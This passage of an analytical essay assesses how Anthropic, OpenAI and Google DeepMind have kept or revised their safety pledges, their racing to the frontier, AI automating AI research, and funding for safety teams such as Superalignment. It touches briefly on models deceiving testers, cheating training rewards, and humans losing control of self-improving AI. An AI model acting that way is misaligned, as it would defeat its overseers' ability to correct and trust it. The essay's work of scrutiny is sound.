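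That is real progress on a difficult research problem, although Anthropic graded its own result. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Anthropic had done so by April, and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Goals like these can show that a company is working hard, but not that the work has made a model safe enough.

### Why Anthropic and Karnofsky wanted the change

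Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and no single company could put the strictest safeguards in place. RAND describes its highest security level, which is supposed to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

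Karnofsky gives less weight to politics and more to faults in the policies' design. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that in 2023 he wanted these policies to push companies to improve their safeguards, try out practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. A large voluntary pause was never a core aim. He still thinks a few companies far ahead of the rest might slow down because of such a policy, but he did not count on it.

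Karnofsky considers the work on ASL-3 a partial success. Getting a model to reliably refuse dangerous requests involves many teams with other priorities, including the engineers who run the service and the staff who handle customers' complaints about wrongly blocked questions. The policy gave these teams a common goal and gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to attend to all their decisions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's filters would be much easier to get around without the policy, though he is unsure whether they were worth all the effort.

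Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the abilities covered by ASL-4 within two years, and people generally took the old policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have much the same effect. Staff could either take a chance on extreme measures or make ordinary improvements and hope that the threshold was still some way off.

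He also felt that the policy was distorting the company's judgement of risk, which is perhaps his best argument. If calling a model dangerous means that the company has to stop, the people who assess it have a strong reason to conclude that it is not dangerous. Removing the requirement to stop should make honest assessments easier, but that requirement also made the assessments matter. Anthropic can now admit more freely that a model is dangerous, and in a close race it can release the model anyway.

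Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic would alert the world to the danger. He expects a long period in which the company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous, and a pause then might look like a false alarm. He accepts that pausing unilaterally to warn others could one day be the best option, but does not want to commit to it in advance.

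This reasoning follows a rule of thumb that fits a good-enough standard. Karnofsky wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", and thinks that burdensome rules with small benefits divert staff and encourage people to follow the letter of the policy but ignore its purpose. He explicitly rejects the idea that the world is stuck at the bottom of Yudkowsky's success curve, where modest improvements hardly help.

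### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote one of the best-known defences of the original policy, an October 2023 essay called "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that such a policy was a better way to get a pause than simply demanding one, because it set conditions for stopping and restarting. When someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, he replied that the conditions were in the text.

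After the rewrite, critics quoted those words back to Hubinger. He answered that he had been explaining what the policy contained, not promising that it would never change. He had also said that the value of such policies depended on governments turning them into law. He now thinks governments are extremely unlikely to do so, and that people should put less faith in the approach. One critic replied that the conditions for pausing had never been clear, because what mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came.

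The dispute also concerns what people at Anthropic said in private. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had been asking its employees about what he took to be an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many denied that the company had ever made that promise. But he says they told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP was a firm commitment, meant to bind the company even when it was tempted to break it, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He does not accuse Karnofsky of this, and describes Karnofsky's comments over the years as clear and reasonable.

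Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in such complaints, but he was surprised that he could not recall seeing any details of who promised what and which decisions people based on those promises. Habryka's account supplies some of this detail, but it is one man's recollection of private conversations, and the employees may not have been authorized to speak for the company.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to drop a pledge that could not work, but still blames it for breaking a promise. These views are compatible, since someone who promises a friend a loan they can't afford may be right not to lend the money, but still owes the friend an apology and perhaps compensation for plans the friend made. Karnofsky would rather people judge each revision on its merits than assume that change is bad in itself. That is a good way to judge the new policy, but it does not settle what Anthropic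 owed to people who had relied on the old one.

Yudkowsky said he might have felt betrayed if he had ever trusted the policy. His remark suggests a different response, that nobody should have relied on a promise that a company can cancel whenever keeping it becomes a burden. That does not excuse Anthropic, whose policy helped it recruit people and look more responsible than its rivals. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that its promise was binding.

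In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz judges the consequences more harshly than the other critics do. He credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments, which is much better than breaking them quietly. But he thinks that it broke important promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder to trust the company and to arrange cooperation among labs and governments. In the second of the two essays, he still expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

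On the evidence, Anthropic did not violate its written policy by revising it, because the text allowed revisions. But it did go back on what it had led many people to expect. Karnofsky's case for the new version is good enough to explain the decision, but the company could have made the same case in 2023 by saying plainly that it would pause only if its competitors did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

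OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, contained something close to a pause commitment. The company could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower.

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 around two levels of capability. A model with High capability could make existing kinds of severe harm easier to cause, and one with Critical capability could make new kinds possible. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

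The same version allows OpenAI to relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Like section 7.1.7 of Anthropic's old policy, this exception applies only after a rival has done something dangerous. In that respect OpenAI's 2025 text is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 text, which lets Anthropic avoid a compulsory delay if it merely lacks good evidence about rivals.

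The reliability of a promise to pause depends on the people who apply it. At OpenAI, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which two executives decide and the board steps in when the case rests on what rivals are doing.

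Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Under the framework, the company monitors its models for Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. In February 2025 it described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other companies did. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and drew far more criticism, mainly because it had originally promised more.

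If a model has reached one of these levels, a governance body inside the company must find the argument for its safety adequate before general release. Internal safety councils can therefore hold up a release, but nobody outside Google can do so under the framework.

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how little outsiders may be able to check in practice. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish its model card until about three weeks later. A model card reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, so during those weeks people were using the model with no way of knowing what the tests had found. The delay is not evidence that the model was dangerous or that anyone skipped the tests.

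### Three decisions under two standards

#### Adopting a policy

By an adequacy standard, a safety policy earns credit only if its safeguards would be sufficient. Anthropic's first policy left the most important levels blank, and the ASL-3 security it adopted in May 2025 was not designed to stop its own most skilled employees from stealing model weights. An adequate project, as Yudkowsky describes it, could make theft hard even for a major government. In their 2023 and 2024 policies, the labs promised to become adequate later, and none has yet done so.

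The safety policies look much better by a good-enough standard. The RSP led to better filters against biological misuse, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks, and parts of the idea became law. Some of this might have happened anyway, but Karnofsky's account of how the policy changed work inside Anthropic is specific enough to be believable. The main doubt is about what people might have done instead. If Habryka and others are right that these policies drew effort away from campaigns for direct limits on AI, that loss should count against them.

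#### Changing it before a threshold bites

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy fails an adequacy standard. The company had said which dangers would require which safeguards, came close to the point where it might have to meet them, and then made them optional. Under this standard, it is no defence that one company could not have met them alone. Anthropic was at least open about the change, which is useful to governments because they now know that they cannot leave safety to the companies.

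The good-enough verdict depends on how far Anthropic's continued work reduces the risk and how much the change damaged trust. The calculation used earlier for stopping alone gives an idea of the scale. Suppose again that a global pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that the chance of survival is 95 per cent with a pause and 60 per cent without one. If the broken promise cuts the chance of a pause to 9 per cent, Anthropic has to raise the chance of survival without a pause by about 0.4 of a percentage point to make up for it. If the chance of survival without a pause is only 10 per cent, Anthropic has to raise it by about 0.9 of a point.

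These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much the change reduced trust. But they show why even a believer in good-enough measures must count the loss of trust as a practical harm. Governments and rival labs can agree on a halt only if they believe one another's promises, and each broken promise gives them a reason for doubt. If Mowshowitz is right about the damage and Anthropic's presence at the frontier helps only slightly, the rewrite fails the good-enough standard too.

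#### Making restraint depend on rivals

This fails an adequacy standard almost by definition, with one exception. Only while Anthropic has a clear lead, it must show that it has contained catastrophic risk before continuing, which is close to what the standard requires.

Under a good-enough standard, a conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one, depending on the condition, because it offers others something in exchange for their own restraint. Suppose three equally strong labs all adopt Anthropic's rules. None is ahead, so none has to wait for that reason, and none has to match the others' safeguards until all the others can make a strong case for safety. The three could behave very well under these rules if they were already careful, but if they started out careless, the rules would give none of them a reason to become careful first.

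One reader of Karnofsky's post made the related objection that companies are not careful or careless by nature, and that a careful company becomes less careful over time if it keeps pace with a reckless one. If the rules in a close race let Anthropic do whatever its least careful rival does, Anthropic's presence lowers the risk only through what it chooses to do beyond what the rules require.

The law might eventually provide the missing condition by binding every company at once. Rules in California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Anthropic meets these requirements through documents separate from the RSP, so breaking the RSP would not necessarily break the law. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this shows the company will write one framework for regulators and another "for real".

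Amodei has meanwhile made a new, very broad promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He gives no threshold for stopping and does not say who would decide. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would find out in time that it could not.

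## Building at the frontier

All three labs have warned against a race to build powerful AI but have taken part in one. Some of their statements about racing are in published documents. The rest are known only from what people remember of private conversations with a lab's leaders, which is weaker evidence even when several people remember the same thing.

### Google's early lead and ChatGPT

Google was in the strongest position for much of the 2010s. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. A year later, researchers elsewhere in Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. By 2021 Google had a fluent chatbot called LaMDA, but did not open it to the general public. DeepMind described another chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022 and did not release it either. In an interview that TIME published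 in January 2023, Demis Hassabis advised against moving fast and breaking things. Safety may not have been the only motive, since a chatbot that invents facts could embarrass a company whose main business is search.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, calling it a research preview. By one widely quoted estimate, it had about 100 million users within two months. Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to users in March. It merged its two main AI teams in April and released its Gemini models in December. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, told The Verge that he wanted people to know his company had made Google "dance".

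Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, but the speed of its response is good evidence that one company's product can hurry another company. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. According to the model's system card, they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the effect. OpenAI had already spent about six months making GPT-4 safer, and it released the model without the further delay.

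OpenAI had an argument for releasing models early. Business Standard reports that in 2023 Altman favoured deploying increasingly capable systems gradually, so that society could adapt and policymakers respond. ChatGPT made many people take AI seriously, and leading scientists signed the statement on extinction risk six months later. An early release can therefore shorten the time left to prepare and also make people use that time better, but nobody has shown which effect was larger.

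### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was concerned the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. To address this, it promised to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it.

The promise is documented, but it applies only if another project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case. OpenAI would also decide whether a project qualified, and it has never announced that one did.

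OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI staff founded it over disagreements about safety, and in autumn 2026 it told investors that it might "imminently" see AI dramatically speed up its progress. But OpenAI's leaders could reply that they are just as close to AGI, so nobody has come close before them. The promise requires nothing of OpenAI in a tight race, even though that is when the Charter's writers most wanted to avoid competition. Altman may therefore have changed little in practice when he left the promise out of his 2026 principles.

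By an adequacy standard, the promise was good, but OpenAI should have made it easier to enforce, for example by letting an outside body decide when the conditions held. By a good-enough standard, it could have helped without being enforceable if rivals had trusted it and slowed down, but there is no sign that any did.

### The first Claude and a disputed assurance

Anthropic showed more restraint at first. It wrote in *Core views* that it had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. It also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

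Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, and a sacrifice of that size is better evidence of its motives than a mission statement. The benefit to the world is harder to see, because Anthropic postponed the chatbot race by, at most, the months between the spring of 2022 and ChatGPT's release that November. Anthropic launched Claude commercially on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

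A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 and published results in which the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. This surprised some people who knew the company, because they thought it had said it would not do this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood from Dario Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen said a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with a similar impression. As he understood the plan, Anthropic would train frontier models to study them but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to release a better model before catching up.

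Anthropic did not put such a promise in *Core views* or in its RSP. The remark in *Core views* about not speeding up progress concerns what the company publishes, not the models it sells. Many employees also told Oliver Habryka that Anthropic had never made the promise. Two people separately remember much the same thing, so Amodei probably did say something like it, but their accounts don't show whether he was making a commitment or describing his intentions at the time. The word "meaningfully" was also open to interpretation in 2024, when Claude 3 was slightly better than a model that had been public for a year.

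Whatever Amodei told people in 2022, Anthropic does not hold itself to second-best releases today. Futurism reported that by June 2026 people generally viewed Anthropic's models as the best in the field, especially for coding. In an October reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had a lead of several months early that year and probably gave up a large part of it by delaying the general release of its Mythos models.

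Amodei's estimate of the lead is also far above the critic CA23's "less than a month". Amodei was defending his company and gave no measurements, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure. But if he is right, Anthropic has at least once had the kind of lead that Scott Alexander's fallback plan requires, and it used part of that lead for safety.

### What entering the race gains and costs

Anthropic's founders started the company because they did not trust OpenAI to build advanced AI first, and they expected to displace it as the leader. OpenAI's founders had thought much the same about Google. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later used as evidence in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

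An example with invented numbers shows what that reasoning leaves out. Suppose that if a careful lab stays out of the race, a less careful rival will be in the lead when dangerous systems arrive. The risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if the rival leads and 20 per cent if the careful lab does. Entering the race gives the careful lab a 30 per cent chance of displacing the rival, which lowers the expected risk by 0.3 × (30 − 20), or 3 percentage points.

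The new lab also attracts investors, trains engineers and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Suppose it brings dangerous systems six months closer, and each lost month adds 0.5 points to the risk because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. That adds 6 × 0.5, or 3 points, which cancels the 3 points the lab otherwise takes off the risk. If the lab brought those systems only three months closer, it would lower the risk by 1.5 points overall, but at nine months it would raise the risk by 1.5 points.

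| Input | Invented value | What supports a real value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of displacing the rival | 30% | Anthropic's rise shows that a latecomer can take the lead, but not that it will still have it when dangerous systems arrive |
| Risk if the rival leads | 30% | A guess |
| Risk if the careful lab leads | 20% | A guess; published safeguards may suggest which lab is more careful, but not how much catastrophe they prevent |
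| Months by which danger comes nearer | 6 | Google's response to ChatGPT shows that the effect exists; its size is a guess |
| Added risk for each lost month | 0.5 points | A guess, which depends on what people would have done with the time |

Amodei would add that a careful lab can also improve its rivals. If its example led the rival to reduce the risk under the rival's leadership from 30 to 28 per cent, the overall risk would fall by a further 1.4 points, because the rival would still lead in 70 per cent of cases. If the extra competition instead made the rival take less care and raised that risk to 32 per cent, the overall risk would rise by the same amount.

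The gains from displacing rivals also do not add up across labs as the lost months do. Every lab can hasten the arrival of dangerous systems, but only one can be in front when they arrive, so each new careful entrant reduces the others' chances of being that lab.

An adequacy standard can be applied without most of these figures. Under it, a lab that expects a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe under its own leadership should not be building such systems, even if the chance would otherwise be 30 per cent. Yudkowsky's 2017 version allowed a project to enter if it could meet all six of his requirements, but he found none that did, and none of the three labs has since shown that it does.

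The three labs fare differently under the good-enough standard. DeepMind had no obvious leader to displace in 2010, so its founders could hardly argue that they needed to stop someone worse from leading. OpenAI did have a leader to displace, but its releases sped up that leader, and it has since lost the non-profit structure that was supposed to make it more trustworthy. Its entry probably fails this standard unless the public attention it brought to AI was very valuable. Anthropic has the best case of the three because it joined a race that had already begun, held back its first model and persuaded others to write safety policies. But that case depends on how much it accelerated the other labs, and its defenders have offered forecasts about this but very little data.

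### Whether safety requires the lead

A lab can enter the race without trying to win it. It could stay somewhat behind the leader, study models nearly as capable as the leader's, and release nothing that forced other labs to hurry. Branwen thought Anthropic had adopted roughly this policy.

Amodei now argues for building at the frontier. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the industry. In his October reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, he wrote that this works far better for a company at the frontier, and that he had learnt this repeatedly. Calvin had objected, among other things, to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled that episode better but stood by the strategy.

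His own evidence for it is mixed. He says that Anthropic played a key part in SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one legislators passed. That supports his claim, because lawmakers are more likely to listen to a leading company. But he also says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that competitors sometimes advertise their looser ones. As far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to businesses under Chinese control. In both cases Anthropic acted on its principles at a real cost to its business, and its rivals did not follow.

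Critics also dispute Anthropic's record on lobbying. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic would not support an earlier California safety bill, in 2024, until legislators removed important provisions. Anthropic may have thought those provisions unworkable, but the influence that comes with leadership can weaken a law as well as strengthen it, and any assessment of its benefits has to include both effects.

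Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes Amodei's hope that Anthropic would become "the pre-eminent company" and "pull the ecosystem along with us", and criticizes him for not explaining why an explosion of machine intelligence would be safer if it started at Anthropic. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit and uses Anthropic's models, told the columnist that he doubts the explosion will happen and expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear. If he is right, whether Anthropic or another company is first by a few months matters much less than Anthropic supposes.

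An adequacy standard allows a lab to take the lead, since Yudkowsky wanted an adequate project to be at least a year ahead of less careful rivals. Anthropic fails this standard because its lead was shorter than that and it does not meet the other requirements, such as security against a major government. Under a good-enough standard, the value of a lead depends on how the lab uses it. The Mythos delay counts in Anthropic's favour because, by Amodei's account, it let many companies secure their systems before models with similar hacking skills became widely available. A lab that used the same months to sell more would have made the race worse without improving safety.

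### Using Claude to build Claude

The lead matters more if AI systems can do the research that produces more capable AI systems, because an advantage could then grow by itself. In the full form of this process, called recursive self-improvement, a model would design and train its successor without human help. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. But it was handing a growing share of its development work to AI.

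By then Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The higher figure in the headline is an estimate by the company's leaders that includes scripts and experiments. Engineers were shipping eight times as much code as before, although Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median guess was that the model Mythos Preview quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

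In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude has to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and a year later Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. An experienced researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The test is weak evidence of how soon Claude could direct research, because the task has a single score and quick feedback, and choosing which experiment is worth running has neither.

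Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, uses AI to develop AI. It reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose and improve programs, had shortened Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that researchers need more powerful AI to make later AI safer, but he has also called racing towards self-improving models risky. Fortune (2026) reported his views after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon worried most about AI being used to develop AI, and it had taken over much of his own programming.

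Anthropic wrote in June that slowing AI development would be good, but that if this let the least cautious developers catch up, it "could leave everyone less safe". In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct" but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

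Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, described the same process to investors as an advantage, a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. By September Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions. A company has to tell investors about its strengths, and Anthropic disclosed the risks as well. But "if at all" is hard to reconcile with a business plan that depends on the process continuing.

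### The MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The day before, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first with self-improving AI despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such systems. They also say it used its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

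The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that it had led the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said only that it had joined the coalition. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publicised the statement, and its co-founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre signed it. At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and more than 1,000 people had signed by the time the Center published its newsletter.

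The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Nate Soares also signed, as did Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed that a lab pause temporarily to see whether others followed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. People with such different aims cannot all be applying an adequacy standard. Some may object to the racing and others mainly to Anthropic's political influence. The text is broad enough for both and includes no specific request to the company.

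Aguirre wants Anthropic to immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to press for a law that also binds its competitors. Tegmark calls Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies on this point, because its executives warn of extinction in public and boast to investors of a competitive advantage.

The Future of Life Institute supports the charge with evidence of uneven quality. The strongest is Anthropic's statement in its own filing that it may "imminently" meet its RSP's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. A weaker item is a 2023 investor pitch that mentioned a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". TechCrunch, which obtained the document, took the phrase to mean constitutional AI, a method of training a model's behaviour in which the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. This is very different from a model designing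 its successor.

The institute also says METR found that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement had sped up AI development by a factor of nearly two. Business Standard reports more cautiously that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was one factor among several. That account doesn't support crediting the whole doubling to Claude or extending it to all AI research.

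The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic has pushed AI self-improvement harder than any other company by focusing on coding. This is plausible, but part of the evidence is what Anthropic has chosen to disclose, and a ranking would need comparable figures from all three labs. The Center also thinks that AI safety groups hold back criticism of Anthropic because its leaders are "roughly" their only source of money. The Center overlooks Open Philanthropy, which has funded such work for years, though a group hoping for a grant from Anthropic's founders does have a reason to soften its criticism.

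Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It had answered similar charges before. After Coxon's resignation in September, a spokesperson told reporters that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei argued at greater length in his October letter that the company had repeatedly made sacrifices for safety and could do more good at the frontier. He treated the share of development that Claude leads, 26 per cent on Calvin's list, as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its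 successors.

Automating AI research fails an adequacy standard more clearly than anything else the labs do at the frontier. Anthropic says that fully self-improving AI might increase the risk of people losing control of AI, and in August it conceded that its precautions might not stop a severely misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. A company that met this standard would finish its precautions before automating its research. The same applies to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whatever they call their programmes.

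The good-enough verdict is harder to reach, because Karnofsky's hopeful scenario depends on AIs doing much of the alignment research, and a lab that refused to automate anything could not provide those AIs. But the same AIs can also make models more capable. Suppose dangerous systems are a year away and automation lets a lab do that year's work in six months. Using the invented figure of half a point of risk for each month sooner the systems are built, automation adds 3 points if the lab builds them immediately, and nothing if it first spends the six months it saved on safety. Anthropic has published how much of its code Claude writes. To judge Anthropic by this standard, outsiders would also need to know how much of Claude's work goes into safety, and whether the company will delay building dangerous systems to spend the time it has saved on safety.

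## Safety staff, computing power and authority inside the labs

A lab that wants to use its lead to work on safety needs people to do the work, computing power for their experiments, and someone with the authority to hold back a model when the results are bad. Outsiders know little about any of these. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety work, which the company did not keep, according to people who knew the work.

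### What a headcount can show

The size of a safety team gives a rough idea of how much it can attempt. If only three people at a lab study whether models deceive their testers, they cannot examine many models closely. But the headcount depends heavily on who counts as safety staff.

A hypothetical lab has 2,000 employees, of whom 60, or 3 per cent, study misalignment. Another 90 protect the models from theft, 100 build filters against misuse and 50 work on policy. If the lab counts all four groups as safety staff, the total rises to 300, or 15 per cent, without hiring anyone.

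Safety work also overlaps with ordinary development. An engineer who corrects a faulty training reward may make a model both more useful and less likely to cheat. Many of the people who built Anthropic's filters against work on biological weapons were on other teams, so a safety headcount would probably omit most of them. A unit that develops experimental products was responsible for the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). One of the unit's two leaders had been chief product officer, and the other had worked on products and alignment.

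AI agents have made headcounts harder to interpret. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Fifty safety researchers may therefore get much more done than fifty did in 2024. But somebody has to check the results, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Headcount is now a weaker guide to how many experiments a team can run, but it still limits how much of the work people can read.

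A safety team's share of computing power is better evidence of a lab's priorities than its headcount, because chips running safety experiments cannot train the next product at the same time. Seniority matters because an executive who attends launch meetings can argue against a release, while a junior researcher may only be able to send a memo. Most important is whether anyone responsible for safety can stop a launch. At all three labs, executives or internal committees make the final decision, so they could overrule even a large and talented safety team.

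### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over the four years.

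*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with six people familiar with the team. They said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. All six spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, so the evidence comes from one side. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

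The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year:

| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 |
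| 5 per cent every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives the team four times as much as either of the other two. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still have been on schedule. A fixed amount also becomes a smaller share of a company's computing power as the company grows. If OpenAI had ten times as many chips by 2027, 20 units would be 2 per cent of a year's work.

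OpenAI could also have defended itself by counting other teams' work, because it promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment even more broadly, as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That could include work on today's chatbots, which the original promise did not cover. Nobody outside OpenAI can check either version without an account of how the company used its chips.

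The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theoretical work for more powerful ones.

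The change was sensible if the important faults show up in weaker models, but if Yudkowsky is right that some do not, it moved effort away from the most important work.

#### Formal power and real power

Sutskever, the head of Superalignment, also sat on OpenAI's board, which gave him more formal power than most safety researchers will ever have. In November 2023 he voted with the majority to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever gave up his board seat. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then found it even harder to get chips, though another said the trouble had begun well before. The sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

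The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid with it, not of endangering the public. The episode still matters for an adequacy standard, which covers who controls a project in practice as well as in law. OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove its chief executive but could not keep him out once most of the staff opposed the decision. A board that tried to stop a profitable launch might face the same difficulty.

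### The teams that followed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in its leaders, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI. He estimated that about 16 remained by August. He was a critic relying on his own knowledge of the company, and his figure covers only people concerned with AGI, so it would leave out many who work on current products. But he described a fall of nearly half, and moderate errors in his count would still leave a large decline.

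OpenAI went on to close or reorganise several other groups:

| Group | What happened |
|---|---|
| AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July |
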